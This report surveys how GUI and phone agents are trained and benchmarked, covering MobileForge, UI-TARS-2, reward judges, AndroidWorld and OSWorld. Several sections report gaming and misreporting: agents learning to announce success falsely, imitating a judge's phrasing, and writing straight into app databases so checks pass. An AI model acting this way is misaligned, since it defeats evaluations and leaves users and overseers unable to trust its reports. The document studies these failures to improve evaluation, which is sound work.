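Designers therefore look for tasks near the agent's current ability. Shang and colleagues chose 75 training tasks by checking whether their model could solve them within 32 attempts. DigiRL trained a second model to predict how often the agent would complete each task, and gave priority to successes on tasks with low predicted rates. *SEAgent*, released in August 2025, presents a desktop agent that generates its own curriculum, a series of practice tasks, and uses a separate model to judge its attempts step by step. A changing curriculum is useful because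 a task that was just within reach at the start of training may soon be too easy for the agent to learn from.

### MobileForge writes its own practice tasks

Someone who wants to teach an agent a new phone app usually has no practice tasks and no program to score the agent's attempts. *MobileForge* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) automates the whole process, with no tasks, demonstrations or scores from people. Researchers at Zhejiang University, the Chinese video company Kuaishou and Tsinghua University released the system in June 2026.

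MobileForge first explores the app much as GUI-explorer does, recording each action and its result. A language model then reviews each recording and writes three to eight new tasks based on what the explorer reached. Across 20 apps, this produced 3,249 tasks.

Exploring an app before generating tasks makes the tasks more varied. Liu and colleagues generated tasks for a recipe app called Broccoli both from its opening screen alone and after exploration. More than a quarter of the tasks generated from the opening screen were about deleting recipes, and none involved the shopping list or meal planner. After exploration, deletion made up 1.4% of the tasks and the shopping list 11.8%.

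The agent then attempts each task several times. After every attempt, a small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, describes each action. A second model, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, reads the descriptions, the log of actions and the last screenshots. It decides whether the attempt succeeded and which steps were reasonable, and the system writes a hint for the next attempt. In one example, the agent had to name a recording "To Be Restored" but typed the new name after the existing one. The hint was to clear the field first, and the second attempt succeeded.

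MobileForge next discards tasks that the agent completed every time. For each remaining task, it picks the successful attempt with the largest share of reasonable steps, or the best failed attempt if none succeeded, and keeps only the reasonable steps. This lets the agent learn even from tasks it always fails. For example, an agent that never restores a deleted recording may still have opened the right app and found the trash, and it can learn from those steps.

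The final stage uses GRPO on single steps. The model receives the screen from a saved step, with the request and any earlier hints, and writes five possible answers. A program compares each answer with the saved action and awards 0.2 points for the right type of action and up to 0.8 for the details. For example, if the saved action is a tap and the screen is scaled to 1,000 units in each direction, a tap on the same point scores 1.0, a tap 10 units away scores 0.84, and a swipe scores 0. The advantage formula then compares the five scores.

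No phone has to run during this stage, so it uses far fewer resources than repeating whole attempts. But the reward now measures how closely an answer matches an action the judge approved. If two buttons lead to the same page, the agent gets full credit for only one of them.

### What MobileForge gained, and from which parts

Liu and colleagues trained two models on 900 of the generated tasks. Training each model took about 80 hours on eight large graphics processors. They tested both models on AndroidWorld's 116 tasks, which use the apps MobileForge had explored, and on 117 tasks from MobileWorld, which supplied no training data. The table shows success rates before and after training.

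| Model | AndroidWorld, one attempt | AndroidWorld, best of three | MobileWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 40.5% → 50.9% | 55.2% → 67.2% | 7.7% → 10.3% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 56.0% → 67.2% | 69.0% → 77.6% | 37.6% → 41.0% |

With one attempt per task, the two models completed 12 and 13 more tasks in the apps they had explored, but only three and four more on MobileWorld. Most of what they learned therefore seems specific to the apps they practiced in, which is acceptable for a method meant to adapt an agent to particular apps. More practice did not always help. Qwen3-VL-8B completed 61 AndroidWorld tasks after training on 400 generated tasks and 59 after training on 900, and it got slightly worse at the hardest ones.

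The hints seem to have helped during practice. Within four attempts, the agent completed 77.0% of 200 generated tasks with hints and 52.0% without. Part of this gap must have another cause, because the version with hints completed more tasks on the first attempt (44.5% versus 30.5%), before it had received any hints. A fairer comparison counts only the tasks each version failed on its first attempt. Later attempts completed 59% of these with hints and 31% without.

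Most of the improvement came from finding the good steps in the agent's own attempts, rather than from reinforcement learning itself. Ordinary imitation training on those steps, with hints, raised the number of AndroidWorld tasks Qwen3-VL-8B completed from 47 to 55, and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, raised it to 59.

Keeping the tasks that always failed made little measurable difference. With or without them, the model completed 48.3% of the AndroidWorld tasks, and with them it completed three more tasks on MobileWorld. This difference is too small to show that MobileForge's solution works, even if the reasoning behind it is sound.

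### UI-TARS-2 practices on thousands of machines

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, used reinforcement learning on a much larger scale for UI-TARS-2, a model with 230 billion parameters. *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes several thousand virtual machines running Windows, Ubuntu and Android. A central manager assigns them to attempts and reclaims them afterwards.

Before reinforcement learning, the model trained on examples that people helped produce. They watched it work on a live computer and, at each step, accepted one of its proposed actions or supplied a better one. The corrections therefore apply to screens the model itself reached, as in DAgger.

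The agent practiced on three main kinds of task: research questions, ordinary tasks on 690 websites, and small browser games. It had to answer the research questions by browsing, without a search API. To make these questions difficult, a language model took facts from sources such as Wikipedia, removed the most revealing ones and made the others vaguer.

A few very long attempts can hold up all the others, so ByteDance's system starts an update as soon as enough attempts have finished and leaves the unfinished ones running for a later update.

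UI-TARS-2 uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older method than GRPO. PPO trains a second model, the value model, to predict the final reward from any point in an attempt. An action gets credit when the attempt then goes better than predicted, so PPO doesn't have to compare a group of attempts at the same task. In a preliminary comparison, PPO earned higher and steadier rewards than GRPO. At first, the value model's predictions often went up when the actual rewards went down, so ByteDance had to train it separately before the main training.

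The middle column of the table gives the scores of UI-TARS-2 after its last round of supervised training and before its last round of reinforcement learning. The previous version, UI-TARS-1.5, is a less suitable baseline because it had also been trained with reinforcement learning. ByteDance Seed (2025), the company's research team, said when it released that version that this training had already significantly improved it.

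| Test | UI-TARS-1.5 | UI-TARS-2, supervised | UI-TARS-2, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (desktop) | 42.5% | 43.0% | 47.5% |
| AndroidWorld (phone) | 64.2% | 64.6% | 73.3% |
| Online-Mind2Web (websites) | 75.8% | 83.7% | 88.2% |

On the desktop and phone tests, almost all of the improvement over UI-TARS-1.5 came from the last round of reinforcement learning. The general practice tasks were mostly in a web browser, so some of what the agent learned there must have carried over to desktops and phones. The supervised version's training data included good attempts from earlier rounds of reinforcement learning, so it didn't learn only by imitating people either.

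As training went on, the agent needed fewer steps for the website tasks and wrote less reasoning before each action. According to the report, this is because an agent makes progress in a GUI mainly by acting, so long deliberation helps little once the agent can predict the right action. In games, the reasoning grew longer whenever the agent reached a harder level and shortened again as it mastered that level.

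### Who decides whether an attempt succeeded

For the games, ByteDance could write short programs that read the score or the number of lives directly. A program can also check the result of many phone tasks. After an agent tries to set an alarm for 6:30, the program can look for that alarm in the phone's data, regardless of what the agent reports. The next section describes how AndroidWorld does this.

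Such programs are hard to fool, but each kind of task needs its own, and many tasks have no result that a program can check. A program also can't score an old recording if the machine it was made on no longer exists. For ordinary websites, UI-TARS-2 therefore scored its own attempts, using the full text and last five screenshots of each. For the research questions, GPT-4o compared the agent's answer with the known one.

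*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measures how often such judges are wrong. Sun and colleagues collected 1,019 attempts by agents on websites, phones, Windows and Ubuntu. Three people labeled each attempt independently, and two senior reviewers settled the disagreements. The labeling took about 800 hours. The researchers then asked 27 models to judge the attempts, and scored the models separately on 284 especially difficult attempts, 70% of which were failures. The table shows some of the results.

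| Judge | Accuracy, all attempts | Failures caught | Accuracy, hard attempts | Hard failures caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7% | 88.9% | 69.7% | 69.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 87.8% | 81.8% | 59.5% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 81.0% | 69.0% | 39.4% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 69.4% | 46.3% | 31.1% | 1.5% |

On the hard attempts, the best judge was no more accurate than one that rejects every attempt. Two thirds of all errors came from accepting an unfinished task as a success, which was also the most common error for every judge.

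The errors of a judge with 90% accuracy do more harm when the agent rarely succeeds. Suppose the agent completes a difficult task in 50 of 1,000 attempts. At the rates measured for Claude Opus 4.8, the judge would accept about 46 of the successes and 105 of the 950 failures, so about 70% of the rewarded attempts would be failures. If the agent succeeded half the time, that share would be only 11%. This is another reason to choose tasks near the agent's ability.

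GRPO makes these mistakes more harmful. With a perfect judge, the agent learns nothing from eight failed attempts. But if a judge has an 88.9% chance of catching each failure, and its errors are independent, it has a 61% chance of accepting at least one of the eight. If it accepts exactly one, that failure gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a real success would get if the other seven attempts failed.

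Rerunning a judge or combining several helps little. Sun and colleagues found that asking the same model again changed 6 to 9% of its verdicts, and that a majority vote among the three best judges improved accuracy by only about one point because the judges tended to make the same mistakes. The better judges are expensive. Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $100 for the whole set, so a million judgments would cost nearly $100,000. Sun and colleagues trained an open model, OS-Shepherd-35B, on about 100,000 judgments that strong judges had agreed on. It reached 85.6% accuracy, and 62.7% on the hard attempts, at a small fraction of the price.

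A less accurate judge can still improve an agent. In MobileForge, a judge with Gemini 3.1 Pro assessed 89.75% of attempts correctly, and one using only Qwen3-VL-8B assessed 77.0% correctly. More than a quarter of the attempts that the Qwen judge accepted were failures, yet training with either judge raised the number of AndroidWorld tasks the agent completed from 47 to 52. Perhaps the judge's errors did little harm because MobileForge selects individual steps instead of rewarding everything in an accepted attempt.

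### Learning to look successful

A judge's errors become more dangerous the longer an agent trains against it. Suppose the agent fails to save the alarm in two attempts. It ends the first by reporting that it couldn't find the save button, and the second by reporting that the alarm is set for 6:30. If the judge accepts the second attempt, training makes that false report more likely. Over thousands of attempts, the agent can learn to announce success without planning to deceive anyone. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score.

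Judges of GUI agents seem to rely mostly on the agent's own account of what it did. When Sun and colleagues removed the agent's text and kept the screenshots, 22.7% of the verdicts changed. Changing which screenshots were given to the judge altered only 5 to 7% of verdicts, about as many as repeating the same query.

Clear examples of agents scoring well without getting better at the task come from outside GUI work. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), an agent trained to assemble a nut, with a vision-language model as the judge, collected high rewards without once completing the task. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports on agents that revise themselves to improve their scores. One raised its score by imitating the judge's phrasing, without getting better at identifying defects.

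UI-TARS-2 is evidence that agents don't always learn to exploit their judge's errors. Its judge had a fairly high rate of false positives on 300 attempts that people had labeled, but ByteDance's researchers inspected the rewards and found no substantial signs of hacking. They suggest that a failed attempt still contains many correct steps, so rewarding it by mistake does some good. The agent also improved on OSWorld and AndroidWorld, where programs check the result. This is stronger evidence, because an agent that had learned only to exploit its judge's errors would not have improved on those benchmarks.

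Several projects try to make the judge harder to fool. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), *ZeroGUI* gives a reward only if repeated judgments all agree. *WebRL* keeps retraining its judge on the agent's latest attempts, so that the training data includes new tricks as they appear. The survey still describes keeping a judge reliable through long training as unsolved.

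One possible remedy is to hide the agent's account from the judge. The judge in *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) receives only a video of the screen, without the agent's reasoning. It learns to recognize failure partly from successful recordings paired with the wrong instructions. But the agent's account also contains useful information, such as what the agent typed on an earlier page, and removing the account made the judges in *OSReward* less accurate by 7.2 percentage points on average.

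### Rewarding single steps

Even a correct score for the whole attempt doesn't separate useful actions from mistakes. If the agent opens the wrong app, goes back and then sets the alarm correctly, GRPO gives the wrong tap the same advantage of +1.73 as the tap on the save button. Step-level rewards, also called process rewards, are meant to distinguish these actions.

In a method released in October 2026, Shang and colleagues first divide an attempt into groups of steps that served the same subgoal, such as opening the Clock app or entering the time. A model then judges whether each action worked and whether it helped with the subgoal, using the later steps in the group as evidence. It also judges whether the subgoal helped with the task. An action scores well only if both it and its group do. The advantage of step $t$ in attempt $i$ becomes

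$$A_{i,t} = A_i + 0.5\,P_{i,t}$$

Here $P_{i,t}$ is the step's score relative to the average for all steps in the eight attempts, measured in standard deviations. In a successful attempt, a wrong tap that scored one standard deviation below average would have an advantage of 1.73 − 0.5 = 1.23. Training would still encourage the tap, but less than the useful steps around it.

Shang and colleagues tested this on 140 OSWorld tasks in Chrome and two LibreOffice programs. The untrained model completed 22.6%, averaged over three runs. Ordinary GRPO raised this to 30.4%, and step-level rewards to 34.5%. The extra 4.1 points equal about six tasks, and results varied by more than five points between runs of the same model. More than half of the test tasks were also used in training. Step-level rewards scored highest in all three programs, so they probably help, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

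The step judge is also unreliable. In one test, people marked key steps as good or bad, and about half were good. The judge agreed with them on 81.2% of these steps, while a step judge from *SEAgent* agreed on 54.9%. In another test, where people had labeled every step, the first judge found 57.0% of the wrong steps, but fewer than a third of the steps it marked as wrong were actually wrong.

Judging an agent's actions before they take effect has similar difficulties. Lee, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested several existing judges for this purpose in *A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents*. Without a judge, Gemini 3 Flash completed an average of 41.4% of tasks across three test suites. None of the existing judges raised this average, and one lowered it to 36.1%. According to Lee and colleagues, such judges tend to rely on the agent's description of what it intends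 to click. Their own judge checks what is at the chosen coordinates and keeps a summary of the agent's progress. It raised the average to 50.4%.

### What the companies disclose

ByteDance has published UI-TARS-2's training method, the kinds of practice tasks, the source of each reward and some of the problems that arose during training. OpenAI says much less about its strongest agents. In its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI attributes the model's abilities to work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, and mentions "targeted training for professional environments". OpenAI does not say there which programs the model practiced in, how many attempts it made, or whether programs, people or other models scored them.

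Without those details, outsiders can't tell how much of Astra's skill comes from practice in the same programs that the public tests use, or whether it trained against a judge that accepts a confident report of success. A user who asks Astra to update a hundred customer records has to rely partly on its report that it did so, and how far to trust that report depends on what the training rewarded.

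## How AndroidWorld tests an agent on a phone

*AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2024) is a test suite that Google released in May 2024. It has 116 tasks for 20 apps, which run on an emulator, a program that imitates a phone on an ordinary computer. It checks most of the tasks by reading the emulated phone's data.

### Filling in a template

Each task is a template with blanks. In one calendar template, the agent has to create an event, and the blanks are its date, hour, title, description and length. A program fills the blanks at random, starting from a number called the seed. The same seed always produces the same tasks, so two agents can take the same test. Changing the seed changes the titles, dates and contents of the apps, which gives millions of possible versions.

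Before each task, the program sets the phone's clock to 15:34 on October 15, 2023, so that "tomorrow" always means the same day. It then prepares the app. If the task is to delete all of Friday's events, the program adds some to the calendar, along with events on other days that the agent should leave alone. The agent can usually take about twice as many steps as a person would need.

The program checks the result with Android Debug Bridge, the developer's tool that AppAgent used to control a phone. This tool gives the program access to the phone's files, settings and app databases. After a task to send a text message, for example, the program checks the message database for the right number and wording. For a few tasks, such as setting a timer without starting it, the program reads the elements on the screen instead. Some tasks require the agent to answer a question, and the program compares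 that answer with the correct one.

### Adding one event

In one version of a calendar task, the agent has to create an event called "Review session for Budget Planning". The event has to start at 14:00 on October 15, last 60 minutes, repeat every week and include a given description. The agent opens the calendar app, fills in the form for a new event and saves it.

Rawles and colleagues' agent, M3A, did not recognize that the "All-day" box on this form was unchecked. Suppose an agent making the same mistake taps the box to clear it, which turns the setting on. The agent saves the event, finds the title on the right day in the calendar and reports that it has finished. The test program ignores this report and searches the database for an event with the requested time and length. It finds none and scores the attempt 0.

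*Coati* (Ying, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents wrongly report success on AndroidWorld. Of the tasks that agents reported as complete, 14.5% had failed for FinalRun, 7.5% for Midscene's agent and 5.4% for Coati, the researchers' own agent. Coati has a model check each claim of success against evidence recorded on the phone. Without that check, 8.0% of its success reports were wrong. The researchers conclude that the check removes about a third of false reports, but the difference could easily be chance, because there were only 9 errors in 112 reports without the check and 16 in 299 with it.

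### Comparing an agent with a recording

Many older tests are offline, as are most of LearnAct's. These tests compare the agent's action on each saved screenshot with what a person did. *Hijacking JARVIS* (2025) notes that offline tests are fast and convenient, while live tests are slower but better show whether an agent can complete a task.

An offline test marks valid alternatives as wrong. The calendar form has five fields (title, description, start time, length and repetition rule), which a person can fill in 120 orders, but the recording contains only one. If the person typed the title first and the agent sets the time first, the agent loses the point. The next screenshot also comes from the recording, so the agent can't respond to the results of its own action or correct a mistake. AndroidWorld accepts any order because its program checks only the finished event.

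### An examiner with back-end access

The agents in these tests are supposed to work through the screen, but the program that scores them mostly relies on back-end access that the agents lack. This limits which apps AndroidWorld can include. Rawles and colleagues chose apps, most of them open-source, that need no login and keep their data on the phone. A food delivery app would be unsuitable because it keeps its orders on the company's servers, where an outside tester can't read them or restore them after each attempt.

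Rawles and colleagues argue that open-source apps are often harder to use than popular ones because their interfaces are less polished. That may be true of finding the right button, but commercial apps also have logins, advertisements and pages that change from day to day.

Researchers can test agents on commercial apps using real phones, where a person or a model usually has to judge the result from the screen. *HyMobileAgent* (2026) presents an agent that completed 82.6% of AndroidWorld's tasks but only 42.0% of tasks on physical phones with Chinese apps. A high AndroidWorld score is therefore a poor predictor of success on such phones, though the gap doesn't measure how much harder commercial apps are, because the tasks also differed.

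An agent can also use the same access to the phone that AndroidWorld's program uses to check its work. According to Ying and colleagues, several successes that other developers reported came from agents that wrote directly to an app's private database. AndroidWorld's program would then find the right event even though the agent had never used the calendar. In *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026), an agent that worked through the command line completed 71.8% of the tasks.

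### From 30.6% to more than 80%

In 2024, the best version of M3A completed 30.6% of the tasks. It used GPT-4 Turbo and read the accessibility tree as text. Adding labelled screenshots lowered the score to 25.4%. Zheng and colleagues' web agent, adapted for phones, completed 15.5%.

Rawles and colleagues had two software engineers try the tasks, with one attempt at each, and they completed 80.0%. This is not an upper limit for people, since most of the errors came from misreading the instructions or from small slips, such as typing the wrong file extension.

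By 2026, the best agents had passed that score. *Improving Proficiency and Efficiency of Android GUI Agents via Self-Generating Tool Actions* (2026) reports that an agent using only the screen completed an average of 15.33 of the 17 calendar tasks. LLM Reference lists a score of 85.1% for H Company's Holo4-27B, at a cost of $0.08 per task. Some published scores are higher still, but they depend heavily on the conditions of the test:

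| Agent | Published score | Score in *AndroidFlux* | Score in Ying and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinalRun | 97.4% | 71.6% | 59.9% |
| Midscene | About 90% | Not tested | 59.1% |
| Coati | 86.5% | Not tested | 86.5% |

*AndroidFlux* (2026) studies how well phone agents recover from errors. Ying and colleagues gave every agent the same model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, and enforced AndroidWorld's official step limits, about ten steps for a simple task. FinalRun and Midscene normally allow up to about 120 steps, and most of their failures in this test came from running out. The two agents could probably have finished many of those tasks with more steps.

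The comparison also favors Coati because its developers had already run it on the whole suite, where it scored 72.4%, and before the final test they corrected several of the faults they found. They ran the other agents as released. The 27-point gap is therefore not a reliable guide for a user choosing between these agents, although it does show how much a step limit can matter.

Even a reliable score of 90% on AndroidWorld would leave much unmeasured. Each task starts on a tidy phone, and Ying and colleagues point out that the benchmark measures only the first attempt at a task. It doesn't measure whether the agent gets faster at a weekly chore or whether the user can trust its reports. It also shows little about how an agent copes after a mistake. An agent called MobileRun completed 63 of 80 tasks in *AndroidFlux* from a clean start, but only 54 when it had to continue from a first error.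 Mobile-Agent-v3-32B fell from 46 to 34.

### The same agent, a different score

Rawles and colleagues ran M3A with three seeds and got scores of 27.6%, 26.3% and 33.2%. To find out why the scores varied, they tested five tasks 20 times each, both with fixed parameters and with new ones every time. The agent never succeeded in adding an expense or editing a note when the parameters were fixed, but it did fairly often when they changed.

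In the expense task, changing one word can change the difficulty. The app lists spending categories in a row that scrolls sideways. "Housing" is visible at once, but "Food" appears only after scrolling, and the agent never discovered that it could scroll. If the test had always used the same category, the agent would have seemed either able or unable to add expenses, depending on which category it was.

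Scores vary even when the tasks stay the same. Coati completed 89.7%, 87.1% and 82.8% of the same 116 tasks in three runs, a difference of eight tasks between the best and worst. It completed 95 of the tasks in all three runs. *AndroidFlux* reports two measurements of GUI-Owl-1.5-32B, with 88 and 77 tasks completed. A lead of two or three percentage points on a single run is therefore weak evidence that one agent is better than another.

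Random parameters also make it harder to pass by memorizing the test. D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues at Meta showed this risk in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026). They recorded a leading model's successful attempts at MobileWorld, a phone suite whose tasks always start in the same state, and used a small script to repeat the taps and keystrokes without looking at the screen. The model completed 32.7% of the tasks, and the script completed 41.5%.

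The script can do better than the model because it needs only one success to copy. If a model completes a task with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ independent attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

If the model completes a task 30% of the time, five attempts have an 83% chance of producing at least one recording that works. The script can repeat that success indefinitely if the task always starts in the same state and the app always responds the same way.

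D'Oro and colleagues built DigiWorld to prevent this. It has 15 self-contained apps and varies their data, appearance and opening screen, giving more than 3.2 million combinations. The script completed 6.9% of DigiWorld's tasks, compared with 45.7% for the model. AndroidWorld varies only the details of its tasks, and even those stay the same if developers always use the same seed. Rawles and colleagues used seed 30 for their main results, and Ying and colleagues used it again in 2026.

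### Longer tasks and lost details

MobileWorld's tasks are longer than AndroidWorld's, and many involve several apps, but the best agents now complete most of them. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) gives a success rate of 82.1% on the tasks that use only the screen, and 85.5% when the agent can take 100 steps instead of 50.

Agents still do badly when they have to remember something that has left the screen. To compare prices in two shopping apps, for example, an agent has to remember the first price after the old screenshot is dropped from its prompt. In *STAMP*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this on AndroidWorld tasks that depend on memory, and told the general models to write down anything they might need later. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 38.5% of the tasks on the first attempt, Gemini 3.1 Pro 23.1% and GPT-5.4 7.7%. These scores are all multiples of one thirteenth,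 so the set appears to have only 13 tasks, of which GPT-5.4 completed one. On a larger memory test, MemGUI-Bench, the same models, in the same order, scored 51.9%, 22.2% and 33.3%. The weakness seems real, but the ranking of the models is uncertain.

### Tasks that cross devices

People often start a task on one device and finish it on another. In *JarvisGUI*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) test agents on such tasks using emulated Android, Windows and Ubuntu machines. They wrote 118 single tasks and used a program to combine them into 150 longer ones.

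The program gives every task typed inputs and outputs. A task that produces a spreadsheet can come before one that accepts any file, but a task that produces a text file can't come before one that requires a spreadsheet. If the two tasks are on different machines, the program inserts a file transfer between them. Combinations with matching types can still make no sense. One deleted a screenshot and then required a copy of it. Chen and colleagues therefore had a language model rate 2,000 combinations and kept only those with the highest rating. As in AndroidWorld, programs check the final state of the machines, and a combined task succeeds only if every part does.

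In the tests, one model received screenshots of all three machines and chose the next action, and another found where to click. The table shows the results for the best pair, Qwen3-VL-Plus and HOLO2. The partial score is the average share of a task's parts that the agent completed.

| Type of task | Number | Success rate | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single task | 118 | 42.4% | Not applicable |
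| Linked parts on one device | 50 | 16.0% | 28.0% |
| Unrelated parts on several devices | 50 | 6.0% | 26.0% |
| Linked parts on several devices | 50 | 2.0% | 10.6% |

The agent completed 8.0% of the 150 combined tasks. These tasks have about three parts on average, and an agent that completes each part 42.4% of the time would complete three in a row 7.6% of the time, so the low success rate alone doesn't show that crossing devices is hard.

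The partial scores are better evidence. They changed little with several devices when the parts of a task were unrelated, but fell by more than half when one device needed a result from another. This happened with all six models that Chen and colleagues tried for finding where to click. The file transfers probably explain some of the drop, since the agent has to log in to a web page to upload or download each file. Replacing Qwen3-VL-Plus with Kimi K2.6 raised the success rate on combined tasks to 11.3%, but the new pair still completed only one of the 50 tasks in the hardest group. Maier (2026) notes in *Crossing the Digital Divide* that the study left out closed models such as Claude and Gemini, so the best agents of late 2026 may do much better.

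One failed attempt resembles the false reports on AndroidWorld. The agent had to create a file on Ubuntu, compare it with another, send the differences to the phone, add a line there, and send the result back. It finished the comparison and opened Chrome to upload the file, but never sent it. It then reasoned as if the transfer were done, switched to the phone, and looked for the file there.

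## What OSWorld measured and what replaced it

OSWorld is the desktop counterpart of AndroidWorld. Researchers at the University of Hong Kong and three other institutions released it in April 2024, with 369 tasks on a computer running Ubuntu. As in AndroidWorld, programs check the final state of the machine, whatever route the agent took. *OSWorld* reports that people completed 72.36% of the tasks and the best model 12.24%. The models mainly had trouble finding the right place to click, and they had too little knowledge of the programs.

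By August 2026, the best agent completed about 90% of OSWorld's tasks. But by then, coding agents had shown that many of those tasks don't require the screen, and OSWorld's makers had released a successor whose tasks mostly take a person more than an hour.

### Small jobs in ordinary programs

A typical OSWorld task is to duplicate the last two slides of an open presentation or fill the background layer of an image with green. The research group Epoch AI reviewed all the tasks and gives the green background as an example of median length, requiring six actions such as clicks and text entries. Only about 12% of the tasks need more than 20 actions. One of the longest, at 104 actions, is to grade students' multiple-choice exams and enter the results in a spreadsheet. College students set the human score of 72.36%, taking a median of two minutes per task.

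About 8% of OSWorld's tasks are impossible, usually because the program lacks the requested function, and the agent passes these by saying so. Most evaluations leave out eight tasks that depend on Google Drive, so published scores usually cover 361 tasks.

### The repair of July 2025

OSWorld's makers spent more than 400 hours checking the tasks before releasing them, but AI companies and other users reported more than 300 problems over the next 15 months. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes how a team of about ten people spent two months fixing them.

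Some tasks had stopped working because websites had changed. Speedtest.net had removed an export function that one task required, and other sites had begun to block automated visitors. Other tasks had faults from the start. One required the agent to double the line spacing of two paragraphs separated by an empty line, but the checking program didn't accept both reasonable ways of treating that line. The makers had classed another task, changing the background of the code editor VS Code, as impossible, until agents found an extension that could do it.

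Even the speed of the computer could affect the score. The setup program pressed the down key eight times to put the cursor on the ninth line of a document. If the word processor hadn't finished loading, the task began in the wrong state.

The team mostly changed the checking programs and left the instructions alone where it could. Scores from before and after the repair still can't be compared, because an agent that had failed a faulty task could pass the repaired version without having improved. Epoch AI says that the lab has since changed another 10% of the instructions and that about 10% of the tasks use live websites, so two scores on OSWorld-Verified can come from slightly different tests.

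The comparison with people has the same weakness. XLANG Lab kept using the human success rate of about 72% from its original study, although people would presumably also do better on the repaired tasks.

XLANG Lab also found that some groups had privately changed the tasks, in some cases to get higher scores, so it offered to run other developers' agents itself and publish the results.

### From 60.76% to 90.2%

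CoAct-1 was the best agent on the repaired tasks in July 2025, but it later completed only about six of the 113 tasks in OSExpert-Eval. General-purpose models passed the old human score in the first half of 2026. R&D World (2026) lists 78.7% for GPT-5.5 and 83.4% for Claude Opus 4.8.

| Date | Version | Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Original | Best early model | 12.24% |
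| July 2025 | Verified | CoAct-1 | 60.76% |
| By May 2026 | Verified | GPT-5.5 | 78.7% |
| August 1, 2026 | Verified | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% |
| August 2026 | Verified | Intelligence-Indeed Agent | 90.2% |

The last two scores come from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official table. Claude Fable 5 made a single run with up to 100 steps per task, without the accessibility tree or a separate tool for running code. The full table, which Intelligence-Indeed Agent leads, also includes agents with such help. The two scores differ by about 15 tasks.

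OSWorld can't measure much above 90%, because about 10% of its tasks still had serious errors after the repair, according to Epoch AI. In one, the user asks for rental cars from the 10th to the 11th of the next month, but the checking program also requires noon as the time on both days. Other errors favor the agent. When a user asks to zoom out "a little bit" from a spreadsheet at 260%, the program accepts any lower zoom, including an unusable 10%.

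### Solving screen tasks from the command line

For *Towards Universal Digital Agents* (May 2026), researchers installed two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, inside OSWorld's virtual computers and gave them the tasks as written. These agents work mainly by typing commands and writing programs, and the researchers added nothing to help them operate the screen. The table compares their results with those of the same models working through the screen.

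| Model | Through the screen | Coding agent | Coding agent, after an audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7% | 54.0% (Codex) | 71.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.0% | 49.9% (Claude Code) | 68.5% |

The automatic scores alone show that coding agents can complete about half of the tasks this way. The audit raised both scores by more than 17 percentage points, presumably because the checking programs had often failed to recognize work that the agents had done. For example, an agent might have changed a file while the open window still showed the old version.

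Epoch AI had come to a similar conclusion by reading the tasks. It judged that about 15% need only a terminal, a window for typing commands. In one, the user asks the agent to force a frozen word processor to quit "from the command line". For another 30%, a short program can replace much of the clicking. For example, a few lines of Python can fill every blank cell in a spreadsheet with the value above it. Epoch AI also saw agents that had no tool for running code open a terminal and download a Python package for editing spreadsheets.

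Together, those two groups make up 45% of the tasks. The coding agents completed more than that even before the audit, so Epoch AI's estimate was probably too low for the agents of 2026.

### Skill with a screen, or skill with a computer

The start-up Steelman Labs argues in *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) that agents mostly avoid the interface, using enormous amounts of computation to work around clicks, and that this approach will fail in software that offers no alternative to clicking. On this view, a score of 86% on OSWorld doesn't show that a model is good at using screens.

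*Towards Universal Digital Agents* draws nearly the opposite lesson, that a useful agent should move freely between the screen, the command line, files and websites, because someone who wants the blank cells filled doesn't care how the agent does it. A test that penalized the agent for choosing the quickest method would reward the wrong behavior.

The critics of OSWorld are right, because a model could gain ten points on it by getting better at Python or at guessing what an ambiguous instruction means. In one task, the agent has to align "the first textbox" on three slides, and Epoch AI's two reviewers disagreed about whether the instruction was clear enough to follow.

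But this doesn't mean the models are bad at using screens. In December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* reported a test that blocks most ways of avoiding the screen. The company gave models 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. The models received only screenshots and returned clicks and keystrokes. They couldn't open the files directly. They also couldn't read a spreadsheet from the page's code, because these programs draw much of their interface as a picture. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 all scored 98%, with partial credit. Five of the models lost no points to errors in clicking, typing or saving. Their mistakes came mostly from misreading the screen. The top-scoring models lost most of their points on two tasks that required following a drawn line.

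The same test supports the practical case for code. When Artificial Analysis replaced the browser with tools for running code, the top models scored two to three points higher and cost much less. An attempt with Opus 5.5 cost $0.94 instead of $2.90. So an agent with access to the files should usually use them. It still needs the screen for a company web portal or phone app that has no other interface. *OSWorld-MCP Benchmark Leaderboard* (2025) presents a version of OSWorld that tests this choice by giving agents both a screen and functions to call.

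### Tasks that take a person an hour or more

XLANG Lab and its collaborators released OSWorld 2.0 in June 2026. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) reports that a skilled person takes a median of about 1.6 hours to complete one of its 108 tasks, 48 times as long as in the original OSWorld. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls (single actions such as a click or a command) per task, compared with about 30 for agents in the original.

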